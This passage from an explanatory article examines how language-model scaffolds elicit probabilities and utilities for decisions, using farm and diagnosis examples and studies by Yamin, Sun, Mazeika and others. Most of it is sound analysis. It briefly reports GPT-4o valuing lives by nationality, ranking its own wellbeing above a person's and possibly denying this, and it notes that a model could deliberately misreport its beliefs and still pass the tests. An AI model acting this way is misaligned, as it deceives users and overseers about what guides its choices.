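0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36, or 36%.

A probability must equal the weighted average of its conditional versions, which is a case of the law of iterated expectation. If the same model gives 50% when asked directly about drought, at least one of its four numbers is wrong. The farmer would plant pears based on the direct answer but avocados based on the calculated one, so the choice would depend on how the scaffold elicited the probability.

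Yamin and colleagues applied this test to the patients in their medical data sets. They asked for the probability of the condition, the probability of each value of another attribute, and the probability of the condition given each value. They divided the mismatch by the directly stated probability, which in the drought example would give 14/50, or 28%.

The baseline for comparison was a random forest, a statistical model that averages many decision trees, trained on the true probabilities and given the same test. The language models were typically much less consistent than this baseline, and none of them was reliably the best. The comparison shows that a forecaster can be much more consistent on these cases. It does not show that an ordinary statistical model would forecast better, because learning from the correct answers gave the random forest a large advantage. Some of the language models'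 mismatch could also come from the run-to-run variation described above.

Models that did well on the researchers' separate tests of whether stated beliefs match actions did not necessarily do well on this consistency test. A model's decisions can follow its stated probability of disease even if that probability conflicts with its other answers, and a model can also give consistent probabilities without acting on them. Consistent probabilities can still be inaccurate. A model that put the chance of drought at 30% whatever the winter was like would pass the consistency test perfectly while ignoring the most useful evidence it had.

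### Does splitting a judgement make it better?

Every scaffold replaces one large judgement with several smaller ones, and whether the errors grow depends partly on how the calculation combines them. In a weighted average with correct weights, the result can't be further off than the worst of the individual estimates. In multiplication, it can be. Suppose a harvest depends on three independent conditions, each with a true probability of 80%, so the chance of all three is about 51%. If the model's estimates are all 90%, the product is 73%, and errors of 10 percentage points have grown to 22. If the estimates are 90%, 80% and 70%, the product is about 50% and the errors nearly cancel.

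The same arithmetic applies when a person splits an estimate into parts. Splitting helps most when the person or model knows more about the parts than about the whole and the errors in the parts are unrelated. It can make the estimate worse when one mistaken belief, such as general optimism about farming, affects every part.

Experiments with models have given mixed results. In tests by He and colleagues, BIRD, which uses a fixed word table and independent factors, picked the right outcome less often than the same model did when it stated a probability directly, for all three sizes of Qwen.

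| Model | Stated probability | BIRD | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 71.4% | 68.6% | 71.6% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 71.7% | 69.7% | 73.2% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 73.2% | 71.4% | 78.6% |

But with the two larger models, BIRD was clearly better than directly stated probabilities at ranking the pairs of conditions. Splitting the question into parts seems to have helped these models detect small differences in the evidence without improving their overall judgement of which outcome was more likely. IDEA did better on both measures, so how a method recombines the parts may matter as much as splitting itself.

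The model also has to be able to do each part. He et al. examined 50 of IDEA's mistakes on each data set. With the smallest model, 58% of the errors came from misreading which factors were present. In one case, an executive rejected a proposal without looking at the data, but the model recorded the evaluation as thorough. With the largest model, this share fell to 32%, and the fitted formula became the biggest source of error, at 43%.

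Cao and colleagues also ran their 37-event test with other parts of AuditForecast removed. Removing the check for facts that share a cause worsened the Brier score from 0.076 to 0.082, and removing the check for facts already counted in the base probability had a similar effect. Adding percentage points instead of multiplying odds gave 0.081. These results all favour careful recombination, though these differences too could be due to chance.

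Splitting a probability into parts does make disagreements easier to locate. In AuditForecast's reports on share-price ranges, about 92% of the base probabilities used the same type of formula, and the forecasts differed mainly in where the agent got its estimate of how much the price would vary. Someone who doubts one of these forecasts can look up the option prices and rerun the formula, which would be impossible if the agent had reported only a final probability.

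## Where do the utilities come from, and whose are they?

To check whether a harvest of 60 should have a utility of 0.7 for the farmer, someone has to ask her or watch what she chooses. Later events can't confirm the number as they can a drought forecast, because it describes what she wants. Research on people shows that the result depends on how they are asked.

### Measuring one person's utilities

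Farquhar (1984) reviews about two dozen ways to measure a utility function. Many use the standard gamble, in which a person compares a guaranteed outcome with a gamble between a better outcome and a worse one. The comparison involves three outcomes and one probability. In *Utility Assessment Methods* (Farquhar, 1982), an earlier version of the review, the analyst sets three of these four quantities and the person supplies the fourth.

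The farmer has already answered one such question, when she said that a gamble between harvests of 100 and 20 would be as good as a certain harvest of 60 if the chance of 100 were 70%. This method is called probability equivalence because she supplies the probability. In certainty equivalence, the analyst instead fixes the chance, say at 50%, and asks which certain harvest is as good as the gamble. If she says 45, then 45 has a utility of 0.5.

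Both methods should produce the same utility curve, but with real people they often don't. *Sources of Bias in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions* reports that certainty equivalence generally makes people look more willing to take risks. It concludes that this and other biases make it difficult to speak of "the" utility function of a given person.

Some answers don't fit any utility function. Farquhar describes an experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky in which many people preferred $45 for certain to a 50% chance of $100. The same people preferred a 5% chance of $100 to a 10% chance of $45. If $0 has a utility of zero, these choices imply

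- u(45) > 0.5 × u(100)
- 0.05 × u(100) > 0.1 × u(45), and therefore u(45) < 0.5 × u(100)

They can't both be true. Most of these people were mildly embarrassed to learn they had contradicted the theory, but very few changed their choices. Tversky suggested that people give extra weight to an outcome when it is certain. If so, questions about guaranteed harvests may make the farmer look more cautious than she is when she chooses between two risky crops.

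As a remedy, *Lottery Equivalents* proposes comparing gambles only with other gambles. It also warns that many standard methods use each answer to construct the next question, so an early bias spreads and can grow.

Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*, introduced a method that does not require precise knowledge of the probabilities. Suppose the farmer finds these pairs of prospects equally good:

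- 55 in a normal year and 10 in a drought, or 40 and 30
- 75 in a normal year and 10 in a drought, or 55 and 30

In both pairs, a larger harvest in a normal year makes up for harvesting 10 instead of 30 in a drought. Going from 40 to 55 must therefore be worth as much to her as going from 55 to 75, whatever the chance of drought, so her utilities for 40, 55 and 75 are equally spaced.

Farquhar recommends using more than one method and letting the person reconsider inconsistent answers. DeLLMa and DecisionFlow do not ask the user such questions.

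### Weighing several goals

The farmer may also care about how much water she uses. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, whose work Farquhar draws on, developed ways to handle several goals at once. The simplest gives each goal its own utility from 0 to 1 and adds them up with weights:

U = w₁ × u₁(income) + w₂ × u₂(water use)

The standard gamble can also supply the weights. Suppose the farmer's income could range from $20,000 to $100,000. She compares a certain $100,000 with the highest water use to a gamble between the best of both and the worst of both. If she finds them equally good when the chance of the best is 70%, income has a weight of 0.7 and water use 0.3.

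These weights depend on the ranges. If every crop would earn between $90,000 and $100,000, incomes would differ by at most $10,000 instead of $80,000. Assuming each extra dollar is worth the same to her, the weight of income should fall to about 0.23, even though she cares about money as much as before. DecisionFlow has the model set weights by how important an attribute is to the goal. A model could easily give income a weight of 0.9 in both cases, which would let a trivial difference in income determine the choice of crop.

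### What a ranking leaves out

DeLLMa has the model rank outcomes, but expected utility depends on how much better one outcome is than another, which a ranking leaves out. Suppose two crops, A and B, have the following earnings in three equally likely states.

| Crop | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 12 | 10 | 40.7 |
| B | 35 | 30 | 25 | 30.0 |

Someone who wants the highest average earnings should choose A. Suppose a model ranks the six outcomes perfectly, and code fits scores to this ranking using the penalty from the earlier avocado and pear example.

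| Rank | Outcome | Rank2Pairs score | One-vs-All score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, earning 100 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| 2 | B, earning 35 | 0.66 | −0.22 |
| 3 | B, earning 30 | 0.22 | −0.22 |
| 4 | B, earning 25 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| 5 | A, earning 12 | −0.66 | −0.22 |
| 6 | A, earning 10 | −1.12 | −0.22 |
| | **Average for A** | −0.22 | 0.22 |
| | **Average for B** | 0.22 | −0.22 |

Rank2Pairs selects B and One-vs-All selects A, from the same ranking.

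The Rank2Pairs result holds for any penalty that treats positive and negative scores alike. The scores are then symmetric about the middle of the ranking, so the top score cancels the bottom one and the third cancels the fourth. For A, the scores for 100 and 10 cancel, leaving the negative score for 12, which ranks fifth. For B, the scores for 30 and 25 cancel, leaving the positive score for 35, which ranks second.

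The size of the top prize doesn't affect either variant's choice. If A earned a million in the first state, Rank2Pairs would still select B. If A earned only 36 there, One-vs-All would still select A, even though A's average would fall to 19.3, well below B's 30.

Choosing B may be reasonable, since a cautious farmer whose utility is the logarithm of her earnings would choose it too. But nobody asked this farmer how cautious she is. In this example, the utilities from Rank2Pairs fit a cautious farmer, while those from One-vs-All fit one who cares only about the best outcome. The researchers chose between the two methods for reasons unrelated to her caution.

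A good reply to this objection is that real rankings contain mistakes, and a model will probably confuse 12 with 10 more often than 100 with 35. The Bradley–Terry model turns these error rates into distances between scores. Suppose a difference of 20 in earnings gives the better outcome a 73% chance of ranking higher. Then 12 ranks above 10 about 52% of the time, 35 above 30 about 56% of the time, and 100 above 35 about 96% of the time. With enough comparisons, the fitted Rank2Pairs scores would be spaced like the earnings themselves, and A would win.

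Mazeika and colleagues use a similar approach to measure models' own preferences, and they also test whether the gaps between the scores are meaningful. They have the model compare outcomes with gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, then check whether each gamble's score is close to the average score of its prizes. The two were closer for more capable models. DeLLMa could include gambles in its batches to run the same test, but the published procedure doesn't.

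It is unclear how much of the spacing between utilities DeLLMa recovers. In the seven-fruit run, the average state-action pair appears in only about 1.3 batches, so few comparisons are repeated. The model can also make ranking mistakes because the list of factors is long, rather than because two outcomes are close in value. Once the gap between two outcomes is so large that the model never gets their order wrong, a larger gap has no effect on the estimates unless other outcomes fall between the two.

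### Does the model rank outcomes as people would?

Liu and colleagues tested only how the models ranked state-action pairs. Human annotators saw two pairs at a time, in shuffled order, and either chose the better one for the goal in the prompt or said they were uncertain. GPT-4's rankings agreed with the annotators' choices 70.4% of the time, Gemini 1.5's 69.6% and Claude 3's 65.3%. Two annotators who judged the same list agreed 77.5% of the time.

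Liu and colleagues call the agreement strong and comparable to the agreement between people. That is a little generous, since coin tosses would produce about 50% agreement if nobody answered "uncertain". But the models can't be expected to agree with people much more than people agree with one another. If there is one correct order and the annotators made independent mistakes about it, each annotator was right about 87% of the time and GPT-4 about 78%.

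The annotators also wrote the paper. They judged what would be profitable for an imaginary farmer, so the test can't show whether DeLLMa captures the preferences of an actual user. Some disagreement was unavoidable because the states give only the direction of a change. If the price of avocados rises and their yield falls, an annotator has to guess which change is larger.

### Does a model apply the costs a user sets?

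A user could instead state her priorities in the prompt and let the model apply them. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, from May 2026, tests this on the same four models and four medical data sets as the earlier experiment on repeated probabilities.

The researchers asked each model for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, they asked it for a diagnosis and whether it could make a decision or would rather defer. They then looked for the costs of a false alarm, a miss and a deferral that best explained the choices, assuming that

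P(choice) = exp(−expected cost of the choice) / sum of exp(−expected cost) over all three choices

This formula lets a model sometimes choose a worse option, but the greater an option's loss, the less likely the model is to choose it. Only the ratios between the losses matter. For example, if a model that can't defer switches to diagnosing illness when the probability of illness reaches 20%, the threshold rule implies that it treats a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm.

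They also asked the models to state the costs in numbers. The next table shows how often each model's decisions matched those implied by different sets of costs.

| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs inferred from its choices | Costs inferred when the prompt included its own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
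| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The weights that the models stated for misses and false alarms described their decisions poorly. They typically put more weight on misses, relative to false alarms, than the models' choices suggested. Asking about a specific patient didn't help much. Users therefore shouldn't assume that a model's stated weights explain its recommendation.

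The gap is less striking because the researchers fitted the inferred costs to the models' choices, so those costs were bound to match better. The printed prompt also asks what the costs "should be" in a system for clinical decisions, not what costs the model uses, so the low scores may partly reflect a difference between the costs a model recommends and the costs its choices imply.

High scores should also be interpreted carefully. In some of the tests, the models almost always deferred. A utility function with a very small penalty for deferring explains that behaviour but reveals little about how the models weigh misses against false alarms.

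Adding a probability to the prompt made the models more decisive, as if the utility of deferring had fallen, even when the probability was the model's own earlier estimate. In Savage's theory, a change in beliefs doesn't alter preferences, but here a prompt meant to supply a belief also changed the apparent preferences. This is another reason to be wary of DeLLMa's ranking prompt, which repeats the likelihood ratings in the request to compare outcomes.

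#### Steering by prompt

In the main steering test, the prompt specified the three costs, and the researchers inferred the costs again from the new decisions. The ratios between the inferred costs usually moved in the right direction, but often too far or not far enough. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to end up near the target, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was the most likely to stop short. Llama was the most likely to overshoot, and DeepSeek-R1 was the most likely to move in the wrong direction.

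Suppose a doctor tells a model that a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, and the model had treated them as equally bad. The correct threshold for diagnosing illness is then a 20% probability. If the model moves halfway on a logarithmic scale, it treats a miss as twice as bad and uses a threshold of 33%. It will then clear a patient with a 25% chance of illness, whom it should diagnose as ill under the doctor's weighting.

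The researchers could predict much of the benefit of steering from the costs that each model adopted. Predictions that assumed each model adopted exactly the requested costs correlated at 0.56 with the actual improvement, while predictions based on the costs inferred after steering correlated at 0.91. Much of the shortfall therefore seems to come from models adopting the requested costs imperfectly.

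This supports having the model supply the probability and code apply the doctor's costs, which sets the threshold at exactly 20%. The probability may still be wrong, but the code will apply the costs as the doctor stated them. These models are no longer the strongest available, and newer ones may follow stated costs more closely, but code would still be easier to check.

### Preferences that models already have

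When a prompt leaves priorities open, the model has to supply them. Mazeika and colleagues investigated what models prefer without being given a goal. They presented 23 models with pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked each model which it would prefer. They varied the order of the options and fitted a score to each outcome.

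More capable models had more consistent preferences. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a loop, in which the model preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. The scores also predicted some behaviour outside the forced choices. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

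Some of the preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They say the same model may deny favouring one country's people when asked outright.

Such preferences could affect a scaffold in which a model ranks outcomes or assigns weights. A hospital using one to allocate treatment fairly would not want a patient's nationality to influence the scores. But the experiment doesn't show that this happens. It elicited models' own preferences, while DeLLMa's prompt gives them a user's goal to pursue, and a model may be able to keep its own preferences separate from that goal.

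The forced choices could also exaggerate a model's preferences, because it has to answer "A" or "B" even if it has no preference. Averaging over both orders of the options removes a tendency to choose the first one, but other effects of the wording may remain. An auditor could test for the practical problem directly by changing the patient's nationality in a scaffold's input and checking whether the utilities change.

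### Listing the goals

A utility function can omit an objective even if its weights are measured perfectly. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert tested whether a language model can identify the objectives for a decision. They took six published decision analyses, on subjects such as evacuating large buildings and planning cybersecurity, in which experts had carefully developed sets of objectives. They asked GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, to list objectives for the same decisions.

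Each decision had a simple prompt and a detailed one that explained what makes a good set. Simon and Siebert scored the twelve resulting lists from 1 to 7 on nine properties, and at least one author of each original analysis reviewed the scores. The table shows the medians.

| Property | Median score |
|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 6.25 |
| Within the decision-maker's control | 5 |
| Measurable | 5 |
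| Practical to assess | 5 |
| Limited to essential objectives | 3 |
| Free of double counting | 3 |
| Complete | 2.75 |
| Separable, so each objective can be assessed by itself | 2.75 |
| Concise | 2 |

Most of the individual objectives were reasonable, but the lists as a whole were poor. Although nearly all the lists had twenty objectives, those for evacuating buildings left out the risk to rescuers, and those for automated driving left out speed and comfort.

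The automated driving lists included a short response time, which matters mainly because it makes the car safer. Decision analysts call this a means objective, as opposed to a fundamental objective such as safety. Scoring both response time and safety counts part of the benefit twice.

The farmer's problem shows how this can change a choice. Suppose avocados score 0.8 for income and 0.3 for saving water, while pears score 0.5 and 0.7. With equal weights, pears win by 0.60 to 0.55. If a model adds "maximise yield" as a third, equally weighted goal with the same scores as income, avocados win by 0.63 to 0.57, because income now counts twice even though the farmer's priorities haven't changed.

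The detailed prompt included an instruction to avoid means objectives, but it improved only 15 of the 54 scores and lowered six. The researchers got better results by giving the model a set of devices for thinking up objectives and then having an expert criticise its first list and ask for a revision. For the cybersecurity decision, this cut the list to six objectives and raised the score for avoiding double counting from 2 to 5, but raised completeness only from 3 to 4.

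Ralph Keeney, who wrote one of the original analyses, said that both of the model's evacuation lists were "better than most individuals could create", but that neither was good enough for a proper decision analysis. Simon and Siebert therefore recommend that people make their own list first, so that the model's suggestions don't anchor them, and then use the model for brainstorming. People then merge the lists, remove overlaps and check the result.

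Simon and Siebert scored only GPT-4o Mini's lists, although they tried some of the prompts on other models and found broadly similar results. GPT-4o Mini is small and now old, so current models may do better. *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, gives the impression that the study scored several leading models.

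### The user, the model or an institution

The same forecast can lead to different choices depending on who sets the utilities. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of an infection and the decision is whether to do more tests. The utilities below are invented.

| Who sets the costs | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Threshold | Decision at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital | 4 times as high | 20% | More tests |
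| The patient, who dreads the tests | Equal | 50% | No more tests |
| The model, from the patient's description | Twice as high | 33% | No more tests |

The patient is best placed to know how much she dreads the tests. But she may never have thought about how bad a missed infection would be, and her answers could depend on how the doctor phrases the question. The effort of measuring her utilities is easier to justify for a major operation than for a routine test. For a choice with a few clear goals, she could write a formula herself, as in UtilityMax, though she would still have to decide what to multiply and what to add.

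Letting the model infer the costs takes the least effort, and it may be the only practical option with hundreds of outcomes to compare. It is also the hardest to defend if the patient objects. In the example, the model reaches the decision she would want, but using costs that differ from hers. At a 40% chance of infection, it would order tests that her own costs would not justify. A scaffold could reduce the risk of such conflicts by showing her the inferred ratio, and the threshold it implies, before recommending anything.

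An institution can fix the ratio between the harms in advance, which makes it easier to treat similar patients alike and gives an auditor a single number to examine. Fixing the ratio also makes sense when the decision affects other people. An untreated infection can spread, so the patient's own utilities may leave out some of the harm. But a fixed ratio can't reflect how much a particular patient dreads the tests unless the hospital allows exceptions.

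Institutions also have to decide whose preferences to include. Mazeika and colleagues tried changing a model's preferences to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, with profiles based on US census data. They report that this reduced the model's political bias, including in new situations. Real citizens might have reached different conclusions, and they could have objected to the result.

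## Do the stated beliefs explain what the model would choose?

Once the patient or the hospital has settled how bad each outcome would be, a scaffold needs only the probability of infection from the model, and code can calculate the decision. But the model might have chosen differently if it had made the decision itself. The record would then explain the scaffold's choice but not the model's. Whether that is a problem depends on how often the two choices differ and which tends to be better.

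### Splitting regret into two parts

Sun and colleagues compare the choice a model makes when asked directly with two others. One is the belief-implied action, which would be best if the model's reported probability were correct. The other is the best choice given the correct probability. They calculate the expected cost of all three using the correct probability, and define

- total regret = cost of the model's choice − cost of the best choice
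- belief loss = cost of the belief-implied action − cost of the best choice
- optimization residual = cost of the model's choice − cost of the belief-implied action

Total regret is therefore the sum of belief loss and the optimization residual.

If a false alarm in the infection example has a loss of 3 and a miss has a loss of 7, ordering more tests is the better choice when the probability of infection is above 30%. If the correct probability is 40%, ordering tests has an expected loss of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and not ordering them has an expected loss of 0.4 × 7 = 2.8, so not ordering them is worse by 1.0. The table shows four things a model might do.

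| Reported probability | Belief-implied action | Model's own choice | Belief loss | Residual | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | No tests | No tests | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 25% | No tests | Tests | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 40% | Tests | Tests | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | Tests | No tests | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A scaffold computes the choice outside the model and always takes the action that the model's stated beliefs imply. This removes the residual, so the scaffold's regret equals the belief loss. The scaffold helps if the model reports 40% but would not have ordered the tests, and hurts if the model reports 25% but would have ordered them, because the calculation then replaces the model's correct choice with a wrong one.

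A negative residual may mean that the model used something in the patient's notes when it chose but not when it stated its belief. It may also be due to chance, since a model that chose at random would order the tests half the time.

Belief loss also differs from forecasting error. If the correct probability is 40%, a report of 95% is much further off than a report of 25%, but it leads to the right choice at this threshold, so its belief loss is zero.

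### Where current models lose

Calculating regret requires the correct probability, so Sun and colleagues constructed a task in which they knew it. The model sees a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, and judges a new case. The chance of a positive outcome depends only on how many of the features are present. In separate conversations, the model states a probability and makes a decision at each of nine thresholds. The researchers divide every regret by the larger of the two penalties for error, so the 1.0 in the infection example would become 0.14.

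With no features or one, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort had zero regret at every threshold. With more features, these models had some regret, mainly because of errors in their beliefs. GPT-5.5 without reasoning had large residuals even on the simplest tasks.

The next table gives results for five features. The "computed choice" column shows the belief loss, which is what a scaffold would have lost using the same reported probabilities.

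| Model and reasoning effort | Model's own choice | Computed choice | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.5, none | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, minimal | 0.045 | 0.011 | 0.034 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high | 0.016 | 0.026 | −0.010 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, none | 0.093 | 0.031 | 0.061 |

Computing the choice from the reported probabilities would have cut regret by more than half for GPT-5.5 without reasoning and by about three quarters for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. It would have made little difference for GPT-5.5 with reasoning, and it would have made Gemini 3.5 Flash's choices worse. The comparison slightly favours the calculation, because each reported probability is an average of five answers.

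Some of the belief loss may not be a mistake, because the prompt does not tell the model that only the number of features matters. A model could reasonably use the share of positive outcomes among past cases with exactly the same features as the new one. When Sun and colleagues treated that share as the correct probability, GPT-5.5's regret with medium reasoning fell from 0.021 to about zero. By the same standard, Gemini 3.5 Flash's own choices had a regret of about 0.004, but choices computed from its reported probabilities would have had a regret of about 0.024. Its reported probabilities were therefore a poor record of whatever guided its choices.

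### Miscalculation or a different belief?

When a model's choice conflicts with its reported probability, it may have miscalculated, or it may have acted on a different belief. To separate these explanations, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 its own reported probability without the evidence and asked only for the decision. The table shows how often the choice matched the action implied by that probability.

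| How GPT-5.5 made the choice | No reasoning | Medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| In a separate conversation, from the evidence | 87.0% | 98.4% |
| In the same conversation, after stating the probability | 89.9% | 99.8% |
| From the probability alone | 87.7% | 100% |

With medium reasoning, GPT-5.5 always chose correctly when given a probability. The few conflicts between its stated beliefs and its choices in separate conversations therefore probably arose because it held a different belief when it chose. Without reasoning, it chose against the supplied probability about one time in eight. In those cases, it either ignored the probability or failed at a comparison that one line of code would get right.

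Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 often made choices that no single probability could explain. As false alarms become worse relative to misses, a consistent decision-maker stops acting at some point and does not start again. GPT-5.5 broke this pattern in 10% to 18% of cases without reasoning, depending on the number of features, and in none with medium reasoning.

Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, also chose better after stating its probability in the same conversation. Its total regret fell on all three tasks that Sun and colleagues gave it, while its belief loss stayed the same because they asked for the probability in the same way. DeLLMa's three-step chain of thought, in which GPT-4 also wrote down likelihoods before choosing, did not reliably improve its choices. But GPT-4 had to weigh many factors at once, whereas Qwen only had to compare one probability with two costs.

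### Training the belief, the decision or both

Sun and colleagues then tried to improve Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward for better answers. They used the constructed task, the hail warnings and the clinical notes, and compared four training regimes:

- Belief-only training rewards a reported probability for being close to the correct one.
- Decision-only training rewards a choice for having low regret.
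- Separate training on both uses half of the examples for each.
- Sequential training rewards the reported probability and then, in the same conversation, rewards a choice that follows from it, even if the probability is wrong.

The table shows how much each regime changed regret on the hail task. Negative numbers are improvements, and the last column is again the belief loss.

| Training | Own choice, separate conversation | Own choice, after stating the probability | Computed choice |
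|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-only | −0.024 | −0.111 | −0.125 |
| Decision-only | −0.184 | −0.032 | −0.020 |
| Separate, both | −0.159 | −0.123 | −0.136 |
| Sequential | −0.008 | −0.122 | −0.136 |

Decision-only training improved the model's unaided choices the most and the scaffold's choices the least. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to go directly from the evidence to an action, without forming a better estimate of the probability. On the clinical notes, decision-only training similarly cut the regret of unaided choices by 0.180 but belief loss by only 0.035.

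On the hail task, the share of unaided choices that matched the reported probability fell by 16 percentage points after belief-only training and by 33 points after sequential training, because the forecasts improved much more than the choices. Training a model to state better probabilities can therefore improve the scaffold's choices while making the audit record a worse guide to what the model would choose without the scaffold.

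Some of the gains transferred to conditions not used in training. On the constructed task, they held up at new thresholds. On the clinical notes, training regimes that used only two-way choices also reduced regret when the model could defer. But Sun and colleagues trained a separate version of the model for each task, so nobody knows whether training on the hail task would help with the clinical notes.

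They also repeated the training with Llama-3.1-8B and describe the results as consistent overall, though the hail task fits that description less well. Belief-only training improved Llama's forecasts on that task but raised the regret of its own choices by 0.042, even when the model had access to the forecast it had just made.

### Does the choice carry information that the number lacks?

Calculating regret requires knowing the costs and the correct probability, and researchers often know neither outside a constructed task. Yamin and colleagues devised two tests that don't require either. They ran both tests on the four diagnosis tasks and four models from their experiment on repeated questions. Each model stated a probability in one conversation and either made a diagnosis or deferred in another.

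The sufficiency test rests on a simple idea. If the stated probability contains everything the model used to judge the patient's condition, then the model's choice should provide no further information about that condition. Consider 100 patients for whom a model states a 30% probability of illness, and 30 of whom are ill:

| Model's choice | Patients | Actually ill |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses illness | 40 | 18 (45%) |
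| Diagnoses health | 60 | 12 (20%) |

The stated probability is perfectly calibrated here, but someone who also knows the model's diagnosis can predict illness much better than someone who knows only the 30%. The model must therefore have used information that its stated probability leaves out. A badly calibrated probability can still pass the test if the two groups are ill equally often.

All 16 combinations of task and model failed the sufficiency test. To see how large the failures were, Yamin and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict illness from the stated probability, then trained it again with the choice added. The table shows how much the choice reduced the squared prediction error. (The figure for Llama on diabetes follows from the published averages.)

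| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4% | 6.3% | −0.1% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4% | −3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 14.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% | 30.1% |

The improvement was clearly above zero in only eight of the 16 cases, so some of the failures have little practical importance. Yamin and colleagues call the discrepancy relatively small for the strongest models. That is fair on average, since it was 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15.2% for Llama. It is less fair for heart disease, where every model's choices added a noticeable amount of information that a scaffold using only the stated probabilities would have discarded.

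Poor calibration does not explain the failures, because all 16 combinations failed again after the researchers recalibrated the probabilities. Random variation might explain part of them, since these models gave different probabilities when the researchers repeated the same question. If a stated probability is a noisy reading of an underlying belief, a choice from a separate conversation is another noisy reading of it. Two readings predict better than one, so the choice would then add information even if the model had withheld nothing.

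### Do the choices move with the number?

The other test checks whether, as the stated probability of illness rises, the model shifts towards actions that are more worthwhile when the patient is ill. If it can only diagnose patients as ill or not ill, the share diagnosed as ill should rise. If it can also defer, the share deferred need not rise throughout, because a sensible model might defer often at middling probabilities and rarely at low or high ones.

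Yamin and colleagues give each action a number d, its utility if the patient is ill minus its utility if the patient is healthy. They sort the patients into five groups by stated probability of illness and calculate the average d of the choices in each group. The choices pass if some set of values for d makes this average never fall from one group to the next as the probability rises. Mathematicians call the general condition cyclic monotonicity.

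Here is an invented example with three groups, in which d is 0 for diagnosing health, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing illness.

| Stated probability | Diagnoses health | Defers | Diagnoses illness | Average d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.10 |
| Middle | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.40 |
| High | 5% | 35% | 60% | 0.78 |

Deferrals rise and then fall, but the average rises throughout, so the model passes.

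In nine of the 16 combinations, the average clearly rose at every step. In six more, it did not clearly rise each time, but the data were consistent with it never falling. The only clear violation, Llama on fever, was small. So the choices usually changed in the direction the stated probabilities implied, though the probabilities did not fully explain them.

Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both tests if and only if some near-rational decision-maker, whose choices may be partly random, could hold the stated beliefs and behave as the model did. Passing would still establish little, because a different process could produce the same data. They note, for example, that a sophisticated model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could pass. The sufficiency test alone is even weaker, since a model that reported random probabilities and made unrelated random choices would pass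 it, because its choices would carry no information about anyone.

The tests also don't constrain the utilities, so a model could pass both while weighing misses and false alarms in a way the hospital would reject.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion with a method that allows for noise. Wilder also worked on the diagnosis experiments. For each case, they infer one hidden number between 0 and 1 from some of the model's answers, rather than treating any single answer as its belief. They then check how well that number predicts the other answers.

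The study used 500 cases in each of three subjects: screening for kidney disease, the results of social science experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is secretly the werewolf. Nine models answered 16 questions about every case. Three questions asked for a probability in different forms, and one asked for a plain decision. The other twelve set a threshold for acting, which was stated directly, implied by how bad each of the two errors would be, or expressed as the odds of a bet. A threshold of 20%, for example, corresponds to a bet that wins four points or loses one.

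For the most capable models, the hidden number ordered the remaining answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second hidden number didn't improve the predictions. In the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the hidden number's advantage over guessing. This is the most encouraging result available for a scaffold that asks for a probability once.

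Weaker models' choices still tended to follow the hidden number, but they switched at the wrong point, and that point depended on the wording. For example, they often required a higher probability before acting when the question described a bet. Such a model may rank cases sensibly but misapply the user's threshold, which code would apply exactly. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model whose thresholds the paper displays, came closest to following the instructions and was almost unaffected by wording. All the specified thresholds were between 5% and 33%, so the experiment doesn't show how the models behave when false alarms are the worse mistake.

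Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's belief about a case depends on what it has just written. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several chains of thought about the same case, and asked for a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the chains of thought. A probability stated in one conversation therefore may not fully explain a decision made in another, even if the model acts on its current belief both times.

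### Bets, contracts and refusals to answer

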